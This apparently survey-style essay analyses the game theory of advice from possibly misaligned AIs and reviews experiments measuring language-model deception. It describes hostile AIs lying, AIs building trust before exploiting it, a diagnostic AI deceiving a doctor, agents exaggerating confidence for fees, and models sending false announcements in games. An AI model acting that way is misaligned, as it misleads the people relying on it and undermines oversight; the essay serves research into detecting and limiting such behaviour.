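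This argument fails if messages are too limited to convey the best action. Collina and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds if the human evaluates all the AIs in advance and uses only the best one. An AI can then influence the human only by offering a better rule than its rivals. They also prove a weaker guarantee for a human who shares honest estimates during the conversation and sometimes picks an action slightly worse than the best.

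### Do mixtures of AIs resemble people?

Collina and colleagues tested the condition on 1,000 ethical scenarios. They used GPT-4.1-mini, prompted to judge as an everyday person would, to represent the human, and a hundred rewordings of that prompt to represent the misaligned AIs. The best weighted combination of the hundred had a mean squared error about 52 per cent lower than the best single rewording. For film ratings, where the target was the average rating from real viewers, the reduction was about 75 per cent.

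A simple average did much worse, and for films it was worse than the best single AI. This is consistent with the theory, which requires only that suitable weights exist, not that anyone knows them.

In a third test, combinations of up to nine language models matched individual respondents' answers to opinion surveys better than the best single model did. But all three tests measured average error, while $\varepsilon$ is the largest error over all states and actions. A mixture could match a person's judgements well on average and still be far off in the one case where the AIs have a reason to mislead.

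Equilibria were also computed for small games with up to six AIs, in which the human picks the best one. The human's payoff was never below the theoretical guarantee, even in the worst equilibrium, and was often well above it. In most cases, adding a second AI significantly improved the payoff.

### When the AIs share a bias

Averaging removes only the biases that differ between AIs. Suppose two used-car AIs each get a payoff of 1 for every sale. Any weighted average of their payoffs is the same whether the car sold is sound or faulty, but the human gets 1 for a sound car and 0 for a faulty one. The average therefore differs from the human's payoff by at least 1/2 in at least one of these cases. This lowers the human's guaranteed payoff from 1 to 0 or less, so the guarantee no longer provides any assurance.

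This game has an equilibrium in which both AIs reveal everything, because neither can hide what the other discloses. But it has another in which one AI mislabels three in every seven faulty cars and the other says nothing. They sell 60 per cent of cars, the most possible, so neither has a reason to change. The human gets 0.7, the same as without advice, and both AIs prefer this equilibrium to the honest one.

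If a rival's AI that scores 1 whenever the human declines replaces one of the sellers, the condition still fails, because neither AI's payoff depends on whether the car is sound. Yet in every equilibrium the human learns whether each car is sound. Either AI can ensure that exactly 30 per cent of cars sell by revealing the truth, so exactly 30 per cent sell in every equilibrium. If the rival left any doubt about some cars, the seller could label all the sound cars and a few of the doubtful faulty ones "sound", and sell more than 30 per cent. The convex-hull condition is therefore sufficient for full information but not necessary.

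Shared biases can be easy to overlook. Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults several medical AIs, each of which favours one company's drugs. They argue that the biases cancel if every company has an AI, which is true when the doctor is only choosing between drugs. If the doctor can also prescribe nothing, the AIs' shared bias towards prescribing remains. Suppose there are two AIs, and each values a prescription for its own company's drug 0.2 more than the doctor does. Averaging their values adds 0.1 to each drug and nothing to prescribing nothing. The best choice of constant leaves $\varepsilon = 0.05$, so the doctor could lose up to 0.1 through overprescribing.

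The condition might also hold because developers aim for the human's goals and miss in different directions. If the errors are independent and average to zero, they shrink as the number of AIs grows. Collina and colleagues prove that $k$ AIs satisfy the condition with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$k > \frac{\ln(2\,|\mathcal A|\,|\Theta|)-\ln\delta}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ and $|\Theta|$ are the numbers of actions and states. With ten of each, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this requires 415 AIs, and the human could still lose 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fewer may be enough in practice, since the formula allows for the worst case. A more serious problem is that developers often use similar data and training methods, so their models probably share some errors, and adding more models wouldn't remove those.

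AIs' uncertainty about each other's preferences may help the human even where their biases don't cancel. In *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), the human again chooses one of several senders. If the senders are even slightly unsure of each other's preferences, the human gets the full benefit of their information in every equilibrium. Collina and colleagues note that this result assumes each sender has some chance of being perfectly aligned with the human.

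### Whether competition reveals more

Economists studied rival senders before anyone applied the idea to AI. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) find that competition can increase or decrease the information that senders reveal. They show that if, roughly, each sender can add any further information to what the others reveal, competing senders reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded, whatever their preferences.

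AIs that answer in separate conversations may not meet this condition. Suppose one AI's messages leave the human's probability for a state at either 1/4 or 3/4. A second AI might want to give more detail only in the first case. If it can't see what the first AI said, its message will change the human's belief in both cases. The guarantee of Collina and colleagues avoids this difficulty because the only addition it relies on is full disclosure, which an AI can make without knowing what the others have said.

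Some evidence suggests that competition makes people disclose more. Wu and Ye's *Competition in Persuasion*, a laboratory experiment with the same title as the earlier paper, compared one sender with two who revealed information publicly in turn. Together, the two senders revealed more than the single sender did.

### Whether the AIs would reach an equilibrium

All of these guarantees describe equilibria, which may be hard to find. *Multi-Sender Persuasion* (Hossain, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves that even with only two senders, finding one sender's best response to the other is NP-hard, so no method is fast in all cases unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Approximating the best response very closely is also NP-hard.

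If the human has a single best action in every state, there is an equilibrium in which the senders jointly reveal that action and no single sender can hide it. With four senders and 1,000 possible actions, ten messages each are enough. But when the human is indifferent between actions in some states, finding an equilibrium can be as hard as finding one in an ordinary two-player game, for which nobody knows a fast general method.

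The senders may also reach an equilibrium other than full revelation. Hossain and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate the senders' payoffs and used it to search for local equilibria, in which no sender gains from a small change to its policy. In randomly generated games, these equilibria typically gave every sender a higher payoff than full revelation did. The human can't do better than under full revelation, so AIs that improve their policies in small steps could stop at an equilibrium that is better for them but worse for the human.

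These results weaken the case for competition less than they might seem to. The proof by Collina and colleagues needs only that no AI would gain by switching to full honesty, not that each AI has found its best response. Checking this takes one fairly easy comparison, between how a developer's AI fares under its current policy and how it would fare if the human knew everything. Small adjustments to the current policy could miss full honesty, because the two may be far apart.

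Collina and colleagues assume that the human knows every AI's rule, questions the AIs in the best possible way and combines their answers correctly, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. They also model a single set of human goals, but AIs whose biases cancel out for one user may all be biased in the same direction for another.

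## Whether the human knows how likely the AI is to mislead

A human often can't tell whether an AI is trying to help. We can model this doubt with the earlier coin game, in which the AI sees a fair coin land and the human guesses the result. Suppose that with probability $q$ the AI is honest and always names the side that came up. Otherwise it is hostile and wants the human to guess wrong. The AI knows which kind it is, but the human knows only $q$.

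### Honest or hostile

If the hostile AI lies with probability $x$, what the human hears is true with probability

$$q+(1-q)(1-x)=1-(1-q)\,x$$

When $q$ is above 1/2, any statement is more likely true than false even if the hostile AI always lies, so the human believes every statement. The hostile AI then does best by always lying, and the human is right with probability $q$.

When $q$ is below 1/2, constant lying would make most statements false, so it can't be an equilibrium, for the same reason as in the original coin game. The hostile AI instead lies with probability $x=\frac{1}{2(1-q)}$, which makes exactly half of all statements true, and the human believes half of them. At $q=0.3$, for example, the hostile AI lies about 71 per cent of the time. The human's accuracy is therefore

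$$\max\left(q,\tfrac12\right)$$

Without the AI, the human's chance of success would be 50 per cent. A human who has a 40 per cent chance of facing an enemy AI still gains 10 percentage points by listening to it.

The human needs less honesty from the AI when there are more possible answers. With $n$ equally likely states, accuracy is $\max(q,1/n)$. A hostile AI has to spread its lies over all the wrong answers, because otherwise the human could infer the truth from the lie. The AI's answer is then the most likely to be correct as long as $q$ is above $1/n$.

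### When bad advice costs more than good advice gains

In the coin game, a wrong guess loses as much as a right guess gains. Suppose instead that a patient has one of two equally likely conditions, each with its own treatment. The patient gains $G$ from the right treatment, loses $L$ from the wrong one, and gets 0 by declining both. If $L$ is at least as large as $G$, a patient without advice can do no better than decline both, so $V_0=0$.

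Following an AI whose hostile type always lies gives $qG-(1-q)L$, which is positive only if

$$q>\frac{L}{G+L}$$

With $G=1$ and $L=9$, the AI has to be honest with probability above 0.9. At 0.95 the patient expects 0.5 from following it. At 0.8 following would give −1, so the patient declines and gets 0. (Below 0.1, the patient would gain by choosing the treatment that the AI advised against, so a hostile AI has to tell the truth some of the time. The patient's payoff is still 0.)

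An AI that is honest four times in five would be quite valuable in the coin game, but it is worth nothing here.

### Overestimating the AI's honesty

So far the human has known $q$. The table shows what happens to a patient who thinks $q$ is 0.95, with the same stakes as before. The hostile AI knows that the patient will follow its advice, so it always lies.

| True probability that the AI is honest | Payoff with correct beliefs | Payoff when the patient believes 0.95 |
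|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.92 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.85 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.80 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.50 | 0 | −4 |

Overestimating $q$ does no harm while the true value is above the threshold of 0.9, because the patient would be right to follow the advice anyway. Below the threshold, each further percentage point of dishonesty lowers the patient's payoff by 0.1, taking it below $V_0$. The proof that listening can't leave a human worse off doesn't apply here, because it assumes the human has a correct model of the AI.

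Underestimating $q$ has milder consequences. A patient who thinks $q$ is 0.85 when it is really 0.98 declines and forgoes 0.8, but still gets $V_0$. Trusting the AI too much can leave the human worse off than having no AI, which is a reason to lean towards caution when $q$ is hard to estimate and $L$ is large.

To make a single decision, the human needs to know only the correct average of $q$, not its exact value. If $q$ is equally likely to be 0.99 or 0.83, following the AI's advice gives 0.9 or −0.7 respectively, for an average of 0.1, the same as when $q$ is known to be 0.91.

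### When a less credible AI is worth more

In the games above, a more honest AI is never worse for a human who knows $q$. This can change if the AI also chooses how informative its honest reports will be. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2018) study a sender who commits to a reporting rule but has a known probability of being able to replace the report secretly. They find that the receiver can strictly benefit when that probability rises.

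An example in the published version of their paper, *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, helps to explain why. A firm invests 0, 1 or 2 in an economy that is equally likely to be good or bad, and a policymaker wants as much investment as possible. With full commitment, the policymaker's best rule is to announce "good" in 3/4 of good economies and 1/4 of bad ones. The firm then invests 2 after "good" and 1 after "bad".

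In this example, suppose an AI plays the policymaker. The firm's ideal investment is 2 in a good economy and 0 in a bad one, and the firm's loss is the squared difference between its investment and the ideal. Without advice, the firm invests 1 and loses 1. Its expected loss is also 1 after either message from the fully committed AI, so the advice doesn't help.

Suppose that a third of the time the AI can replace the report, in which case it always says "good". If it kept the old rule for the remaining reports, "good" would raise the firm's probability of a good economy only to 0.625, and the firm would invest 1. The firm invests 2 only if the probability reaches 0.75, which requires the AI to commit to complete honesty in the two thirds of cases where it can't replace the report. A report of "bad" is then always true, and the firm's expected loss falls to 2/3. The risk of a replaced report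 helps the firm because the AI has to compensate by making the other reports more honest.

### Limiting what the AI can see

A human who doubts an AI can also restrict its influence before it gives any advice. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study a designer who uses an AI that may be aligned or misaligned to help decide which patients to treat. The score is 1 for treating a patient who needs it, −1 for treating one who doesn't, and 0 for not treating.

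The designer chooses which patient attributes the AI sees, such as diet or the timing of symptoms. The designer knows how common each attribute is but not how it relates to the need for treatment. The AI knows this relationship and reports on it, and the designer treats every group in which at least half of the patients need treatment according to the report. An aligned AI reports the truth, while a misaligned one can lie as long as its report agrees with the treatment rates the designer already knows from past data.

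This check catches only some lies. Suppose that 40 per cent of patients need treatment, and that an attribute splits all patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent. At best, everyone in the smaller group needs treatment and the AI reports this, so the designer scores 0.4. At worst, the same patients need treatment, but the AI reports that nobody in the smaller group does and that two thirds of the larger group do. This report passes the check because two thirds of 60 per cent is 40 per cent, the known rate. The designer then treats the whole larger group, where nobody needs it, and scores −0.6. Without the AI, the designer would treat nobody and score 0.

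The known rate is a stronger check when few patients need treatment. Suppose only 30 per cent do, and the AI sees a single attribute that 10 per cent of patients have. The AI can get the designer to treat that 10 per cent. It can't get the designer to treat the other 90 per cent, because that would require at least 45 per cent of all patients to need treatment. The designer therefore scores between −0.1 and 0.1. If the designer reveals an attribute that a share $s$ of patients have, with $s$ at most 0.3, the score is between $-s$ and $s$, so the designer can choose how much to risk by choosing how rare the attribute is.

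Fudenberg and Liang give the worst case a weight $\alpha$, which one can read as the probability that the AI is misaligned. The designer's weighted score is then

$$(1-\alpha)\,s-\alpha\,s=(1-2\alpha)\,s$$

If $\alpha$ is above 1/2, the designer should show the AI nothing. If it is below 1/2, the designer should reveal an attribute that singles out the same share of patients as need treatment, here 30 per cent. The cutoff is the same as in the coin game because a mistaken treatment again does as much harm as a correct one does good. This result holds when fewer than a third or more than two thirds of patients in each known subgroup need treatment.

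Between those limits, a misaligned AI has more room to lie, and over some range the best choice is a compromise. When 40 per cent need treatment, the designer has three choices.

| What the AI sees | Worst case | Best case | Best choice when the weight on the worst case is |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attribute that 40% of patients have | −0.6 | 0.4 | below 1/3 |
| An attribute that just under 20% have | −0.2 | 0.2 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
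| Nothing | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |

The compromise uses just under 20 per cent so that the remaining group is slightly too large for the AI to claim that half of it needs treatment. With several subgroups, a designer who becomes more worried about the AI should first restrict it this way in those where the need for treatment is furthest from 50 per cent.

Reading $\alpha$ as a probability takes some care, because the best and worst cases differ in more than the AI's goals. The best case assumes that the attribute picks out exactly the patients who need treatment, and the worst case assumes that it picks out patients who don't. If the attribute is unrelated to need, an aligned AI adds nothing, but a misaligned AI can still claim that the attribute is decisive. If 30 per cent of patients need treatment and 10 per cent have the attribute, a designer who acts on that claim would treat seven patients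 wrongly for every three treated correctly and score −0.04. A designer who expects most attributes to be irrelevant should therefore want the probability of alignment to be higher than 1/2.

Knowing how strongly an attribute can count against treatment helps the designer. Fudenberg and Liang consider a designer choosing among attributes that may prove a patient needs treatment but can never prove that a patient doesn't. When 30 per cent of patients need treatment, this raises the cutoff for shutting the AI out from 0.5 to about 0.71. At a weight of 0.5, the best choice is an attribute that about 16 per cent of patients have, chosen so that at least 16 per cent of any group must need treatment. Even a lying AI then directs some of the treatment to people who need it.

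In all of these cases, a designer who judges $\alpha$ correctly can secure $V_0$ by showing the AI nothing, but one who misjudges it can still do worse. With 30 per cent in need, a designer who thinks $\alpha$ is 0.2 gives the AI full scope and expects a score of 0.18. If $\alpha$ is really 0.7, the weighted score is −0.12.

### A deceptive AI that corrects the human

A human's ignorance of an AI's deception doesn't always harm the people affected by it. *AI, Pluralism, and (Social) Compensation* (Swaminathan and Danks, 2024) describes a doctor who likes performing interesting surgery and so judges patients to be sicker than they are. An AI rewarded for accurate diagnoses learns to understate how sick patients are, to offset the doctor's expected upward adjustment. If the doctor always adds 2 points to a severity score, an AI that reports 2 points too few leads the doctor to the correct score.

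The patient gains from this, but the doctor gets less of the surgery they wanted. The correction depends on the doctor not noticing it. Swaminathan and Danks warn that each side could keep increasing its adjustment, and that a doctor who discovers the deception might reject the AI altogether.

Their appendix models a human who faces an honest AI with probability 0.6 and a dishonest one otherwise. The AI either provides data alone or adds a recommendation, and the human then chooses between two responses. In the equilibrium they report, the honest AI recommends in 117 cases out of 118 and the dishonest one in 44 out of 59. But this equilibrium is impossible because it requires the human to choose one of the responses with probability 59/37, which is greater than 1.

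Solving the game again with the same payoffs gives two possible outcomes. Either both kinds of AI provide data alone and the human gets 1.32, or both make a recommendation and the human gets 0.36. In both outcomes, the human learns nothing about the AI's honesty from its choice. The game doesn't include the option of having no AI, so there is no $V_0$ to compare these payoffs with, and we can't tell from it whether the human gains.

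### An enemy that waits

People usually consult an adviser more than once, and can check its earlier advice against what happened. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models someone who must decide whether to trust an adviser with unknown motives. The adviser becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, and in some situations it then benefits from exploiting that reputation. According to Bils, Judd and Smith's (2024) summary of this research, advisers usually build trust early and exploit it later, which destroys it.

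Two rounds of the coin game are enough to produce this pattern. In each round, the same AI says how a coin landed, the human bets on the outcome at even odds, and the human then sees the coin. The human can bet up to 1 in the first round and up to 10 in the second. An honest AI never errs, so a single false statement proves the AI is hostile, and the human then stops betting.

If a hostile AI lies at once, the human loses only the first bet. If it tells the truth first and lies afterwards, the human wins the first bet and loses the second. The AI therefore prefers to wait whenever the second bet is more than twice the first. When the human bets the maximum both times, the AI gives up 1 to take 10.

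| Human's bets | Result with an honest AI | Worst result with a hostile AI | Average if $q=0.6$ | Average if $q=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 10 | +11 | −9 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| 1, then 2 | +3 | −1 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over two rounds, a human who knows the probability $q$ that the AI is honest gains on average whether $q$ is 0.6 or 0.4. In a single round, an AI with $q = 0.4$ would not help the human. Repetition helps because a hostile AI must either lie early for a small win or give good advice first.

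Betting the maximum is a mistake at $q=0.4$, and the first round does not help the human avoid it. If every hostile AI waits, all AIs give accurate advice in the first round, so accurate advice is no evidence of honesty. A human who starts out believing that $q$ is 0.6 will still believe it when the large bet comes.

A human with no idea of $q$ can limit the damage by starting small. Suppose that the human bets $b$ in the first round and doubles the bet after every true statement. Whenever the first lie comes, the human has lost only $b$ overall, because the earlier winnings cover the rest of the losing bet. An AI that stays honest for $n$ rounds earns the human $(2^n-1)\,b$. The average result is therefore positive whenever

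$$q>\frac{1}{2^n}$$

With ten rounds, advice from an AI that is honest with a probability of only 1 per cent has some value, although $b$ may have to be very small if there is a limit on the final bet. The strategy works only if the human can choose the size of each bet and check every answer before placing the next, and if honest AIs never make mistakes. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) describes a version of Sobel's game in which advisers have imperfect information, so a wrong answer does not prove that an adviser is hostile. A hostile adviser in this version sometimes tells the truth to build its reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

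A human who bets 1 and then 10 is worse off if an enemy waits to lie, since the human would lose only 1 to an immediate lie. *Good Lies* (2019) makes a related point about politicians with expert advisers. Some misreporting can be better than truth-telling because it leads to better-informed decisions later, but only if the lies are more likely to come from biased experts.

Hiding the stakes from a misaligned AI would also make it harder for the AI to wait for a high-stakes task before misleading the human. Fudenberg and Liang cite earlier work that proposes testing an AI without revealing whether a task is real. If the AI has imperfect recall and there are enough tests, the human gets the best possible result, because a misaligned AI either gets caught at some point or behaves well to avoid detection.

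### Honest advisers who protect their reputation

Concern for reputation can also make a well-meaning adviser lie. In Morris's model, an adviser gives advice to the same decision maker twice. The state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the adviser sees a signal that is usually right. The decision maker chooses a number, and their loss is the squared distance between that number and the state. A good adviser shares the decision maker's goals, while a bad one always wants a higher number.

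A bad adviser says "1" more often than a good one, so saying "1" looks suspicious. Suppose the signal is right 3/4 of the time, the adviser is good with probability 1/2, good advisers report the signal truthfully, and bad ones always say "1". An adviser who says "1" and turns out to be right is good with probability 0.43, down from 0.5. If the advice is wrong, the probability drops to 0.2. Saying "0" proves that the adviser is good, even if the state turns out to be 1.

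A good adviser who sees the signal 1 therefore has a reason to say "0", to be believed next time. In the used-car example, a well-meaning AI that people suspect of pushing sales might call a sound car "faulty" so that they trust it about the next car.

Morris proves that if the second decision is important enough compared with the first, the first round of advice conveys no information. As good advisers say "0" more often, saying "1" does more damage to an adviser's reputation. "0" also becomes less informative, so a false "0" does less harm to the current decision. Both effects lead good advisers to say "0" even more often, until even a bad adviser has no reason to advise differently.

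The decision maker still gains over the whole relationship. In the second round the adviser has no reputation left to protect, so a good adviser tells the truth and a bad one says "1" (assuming the players don't settle on babbling). With the numbers above, the expected loss in that round is 0.229, compared with 0.25 without advice. In the first round it is 0.25 with or without advice.

A decision maker with no memory might do better, because a good adviser would then have no reputation to protect and would tell the truth in both rounds. But memory can also make a bad adviser lie less in the first round, and it helps the decision maker judge the adviser in the second. Morris finds that memory can help or hurt overall. If the first decision matters more than the second, there is an equilibrium in which good advisers are always truthful and memory helps. Advice breaks down completely only when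 the first decision is relatively unimportant, so the loss is limited.

This distortion depends on what the bad adviser wants. If a bad adviser wants the decision maker to be wrong, as in Sobel's model, telling the truth doesn't make a good adviser look like a bad one. The problem also disappears if advisers have perfect information or can prove afterwards what they saw. Adding more rounds doesn't reliably remove it. Morris gives an example where informative advice is impossible even though the game has no final round, the good adviser is extremely patient and the bad one is extremely impatient.

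### AIs that exaggerate their confidence

An AI agent that earns a fee for each task has a reason to overstate its chance of success. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who can do a task herself, which takes effort but always works, or pay an agent that may fail. The agent knows how likely it is to succeed and reports high or low confidence. An honest agent reports truthfully, while a strategic one chooses its reports to maximise its fees over two rounds. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how often it gets tasks it can do well. If she does a task herself, she doesn't learn whether the agent would have succeeded.

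Suppose that a completed task is worth 1 to the user, the fee is 0.2 and doing the task herself costs 0.6, so her payoff without the agent is 0.4. Half of all tasks are easy for the agent, which completes them with probability 0.9. It completes the others with probability 0.2. In the last round a strategic agent always reports high confidence. If the agent is honest with probability $h$, hiring it on high reports changes the user's payoff by

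$$0.5\times 0.3-0.5\,(1-h)\times 0.4=0.15-0.2\,(1-h)$$

The user gains if $h$ is above 1/4. If only 30 per cent of tasks were easy, $h$ would have to be above about 0.68. The user therefore needs to know both how capable and how honest the agent is.

Arghal and colleagues prove that strategic agents never report honestly in equilibrium, in either round. If the user expected honest reports, she would blame every failure on bad luck, so the agent could exaggerate without damaging its reputation. In the first round, the agent always claims high confidence if the user would hire it again even after a failure. If she would stop trusting it after a failure, and it cares enough about the next fee, it exaggerates only some of the time. It then exaggerates more often when its reputation is better. In some equilibria the agent also reports low confidence on easy tasks, but these exist only if the user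 thinks that most agents are strategic.

Arghal and colleagues tested whether a language model behaves this way by putting one in the agent's role and giving it its true chance of success. It reported high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks that it would probably fail. Where the theory predicts that it would always exaggerate, it did so about 72 per cent of the time, apparently because it underestimated how willing the user was to hire it.

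The incentive had a similar effect on real mathematics questions, where the model had to judge its own chance of being right. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10 percentage points when it was asked directly and by 19 points in the game. When it was at least 90 per cent confident in an answer, it was right 87 per cent of the time outside the game and 74 per cent of the time within it.

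Arghal and colleagues then simulated two kinds of user, each following fixed rules, and calculated how much they would lose from the measured behaviour over both rounds. A naive user, who believes every report, loses 68 per cent of what she would gain from an honest agent. On average she is still better off than with no agent, but she is worse off when the agent's ability is low, unless it is very likely to be honest.

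A sophisticated user knows the agent's reporting strategy and adjusts for it. This recovers only 29 per cent of the naive user's loss, because the reports omit the information needed to recover the rest. If her beliefs about the agents she faces are correct, she keeps about half of the possible gain and can't do worse than with no agent, since she can always do the task herself.

When every agent is strategic, the naive user is worse off than with no agent unless more than 64 per cent of agents are highly capable. Above 73 per cent, she does better than a sophisticated user who misjudges how honest and capable agents are, because that user turns away too many agents worth hiring.

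## How language models and people behave in these games

The theory assumes that the AI chooses messages to maximise its own payoff. Most of the results so far also assume that the human knows how it chooses them. Most experiments test either the AI's behaviour or the human's. Some use a language model as the sender and a formula or another model as the receiver. Others give people advice from an AI whose accuracy the researchers control.

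### Language models as biased advisers

*Truthful AI Advisors* tests eight language models in the Crawford-Sobel game, where the AI's payoff is highest when the human overestimates the state by a bias $b$. Four of the models are ordinary chat models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B), and four reason at length before answering (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3). Each model saw the state, the bias and the payoff rule, then sent one short message. The prompt was neutral, told the model to maximise its own payoff, or stressed honesty. Every combination of model, bias and prompt used the same 200 states.

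The benchmark measures informativeness by normalised mutual information, which is 1 if the messages fully reveal the state and 0 if they are unrelated to it. The table compares the models' average with the most informative equilibrium. (The averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16.4 per cent of its messages.)

| Bias | Most informative equilibrium | Models |
|---|---|---|
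| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models became less informative as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but they always revealed far more than any equilibrium allows. They typically sent a single number equal to the state plus the bias, rather than an interval. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 per cent of the numbers were within 0.002 of that sum. The models revealed almost the same amount when asked to be honest as when asked to maximise their payoff.

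It is unclear whether these messages are lies. Almost all of them are if the number is a claim about the state, but if it is a suggestion about what to choose, the AI is openly stating its preference. Either way, a human who knows the AI's usual bias can subtract it.

Both kinds of human do much better with the AI than without it. The table gives the human's expected loss at a bias of 0.12.

| Human | Expected loss |
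|---|---|
| Has no AI | 0.083 |
| Plays the most informative equilibrium | 0.035 |
| Believes the model's number | at most 0.014 |
| Allows for the model's habit | about 0.002 |

The last figure follows from the models' median loss of 0.0163. The models would lose $b^2 = 0.0144$ even if the human knew the state exactly, and the rest comes from the human's errors.

These results cover only small biases, so they don't show what messages the models would send once the bias passes about 0.289, where believing the AI becomes worse than having no AI. The receiver is also a regression fitted to each model's messages, so the experiment measures how much a person could learn from these models rather than how much people actually learn.

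### Why the equilibrium hint made the models worse off

In a further test, the prompt also gave the number of intervals in the most informative equilibrium. The reasoning models then often named a correct equilibrium interval. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84 to 99 per cent of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 ranged from 20 to 64 per cent. The four chat models essentially never did.

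The hint raised the model's own loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias. *Truthful AI Advisors* attributes this to the receiver, a regression that estimates the average state behind each message. Its choices are right on average whatever rule the model uses. The model's expected loss is therefore the human's loss plus $b^2$, and the model can reduce it only by telling the human more. At a bias of 0.12, the model's expected loss is 0.014 under full disclosure and 0.050 in the equilibrium.

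A receiver that adjusts to any rule the model adopts removes the usual incentive to exaggerate. The model is then in the position of a sender who has committed to a known rule, and with these payoffs such a sender reveals everything. *Truthful AI Advisors* therefore scores language models as if they had committed to a rule, although it argues that they can't. It concludes that the stronger models can communicate strategically but don't tend to, and acknowledges that doing so would not have raised their payoffs in this setting.

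Most of the models may not even be able to work out the equilibrium. When the prompt gave an impossible number of intervals, Gemini 3.5 Flash still stated an interval from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35 per cent of its messages, while no other model did so in more than 2 per cent. GPT-5.5 usually used the false number, so it may have been applying a familiar formula to whatever the prompt supplied.

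### False messages without a prompt to deceive

In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?* (2025), Taylor and Bergen used games in which a false message could benefit the model. The model secretly chooses action A or B and sends the other player a message in its own words. The other player then chooses A or B. The state is therefore the model's own action. Taylor and Bergen count a message as deceptive if it claims the action the model did not choose, whether or not the model intended to deceive. Most versions of the prompt don't mention lying.

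Taylor and Bergen ran eight models 144 times in each of several conditions. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if the actions match and the other wins if they differ, so their interests are opposed. In Stag Hunt, both players do best by choosing A together, but B is safer. In a third game, which they call Nihilism, every payoff is zero. They also tried Matching Pennies with the other player moving before the message arrived, and with a reminder to the model that lying is morally wrong. The table shows the percentage of runs with a deceptive message.

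| Model | Matching Pennies | Stag Hunt | All payoffs zero | Other player has already moved | Reminder about lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixtral 8x7b | 5 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 16 | 13 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus | 22 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet | 28 | 22 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70b | 28 | 24 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
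| Llama 3 70b | 49 | 42 | 22 | 17 | 40 |

Five models deceived significantly more in Matching Pennies than when every payoff was zero, and they also deceived more when the message could still affect the other player's choice. This supports the theory's assumption that incentives drive misinformation, at least for the larger models. But most of them were truthful or vague in most runs of Matching Pennies, where a rational opponent's messages would carry no useful information.

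Taylor and Bergen also asked whether models that reason better respond more to incentives. They compared scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, with the increase in deception from one condition to another. For the comparison between Matching Pennies and Stag Hunt, the correlation across seven models was 0.81 ($p = 0.028$). The correlations for the other two comparisons were also positive but not significant, and Taylor and Bergen call the evidence weak. A standard correction for testing three correlations would require a $p$-value below 0.017, so even the strongest result would not be significant.

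Someone who believed GPT-4 Turbo's messages in Matching Pennies would predict its action correctly at most 84 per cent of the time, compared with at most 51 per cent for Llama 3 70b. These are upper limits because a vague message doesn't count as deceptive but doesn't help the reader either. Because the AI is the opponent, the natural comparison is with a silent AI rather than no AI. The deception rates alone don't show whether the messages leave the reader better off than silence, since a model that usually chose A would be easy to predict even if it said nothing.

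In 164 of the 172 deceptive Stag Hunt messages, the model announced A when it had chosen B. A reader who believes this takes the risky action alone. That can leave the reader worse off than no message would, even though both players would gain from cooperating.

### Newer models, and lies that do no harm

The models in Taylor and Bergen's study date from 2023 and 2024. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick) in six games with five AI players each. In every round, each model wrote a private plan, announced an action publicly and then acted.

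How often a model acted against its own announcement depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 did so 15.3 per cent of the time in one game and 96.7 per cent in another. Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 0 to 61.9 per cent and Llama-4-Maverick from 10.2 to 98.6 per cent. In the games where this happened most, over 90 per cent of the broken announcements were already in the model's private plan. A human who has learned how often a model misleads in one task therefore can't assume the same rate in another, so the theory's assumption that the human knows the sending rule is harder to meet in practice.

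One of the games also shows why the rate of false statements is a poor guide to harm. Five diners split a bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive meal, although all would be better off if everyone ordered the cheap one. GPT-5.2 and Llama-4-Maverick players ordered something other than what they had announced at almost the same rate, 96.7 and 98.4 per cent. The GPT-5.2 players all ordered expensive meals and got a payoff of 2.00 each. The Llama players announced expensive meals but ordered cheap ones, and averaged 2.99, just under the 3.00 each would get if everyone ordered the cheap meal.

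In groups that mixed models, some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as cheap talk. The resulting payoff gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten, so they did not close with experience. Every player was an AI and every game included announcements, so the study has no baseline for a human without an AI.

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a resource-sharing game where AI players declare their next move and can attack each other. Their declarations were false 44 per cent of the time when the rules did not permit lying and 65 per cent when they did.

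### People as senders

People also tend to reveal more than the theory predicts. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) reviews experiments in which human senders overcommunicate even when they play only once. One is Cai and Wang's 2006 laboratory test of the Crawford-Sobel game. According to *Truthful AI Advisors*, senders in that test transmitted less information when their interests diverged from the receiver's, but often more than the most informative equilibrium allows.

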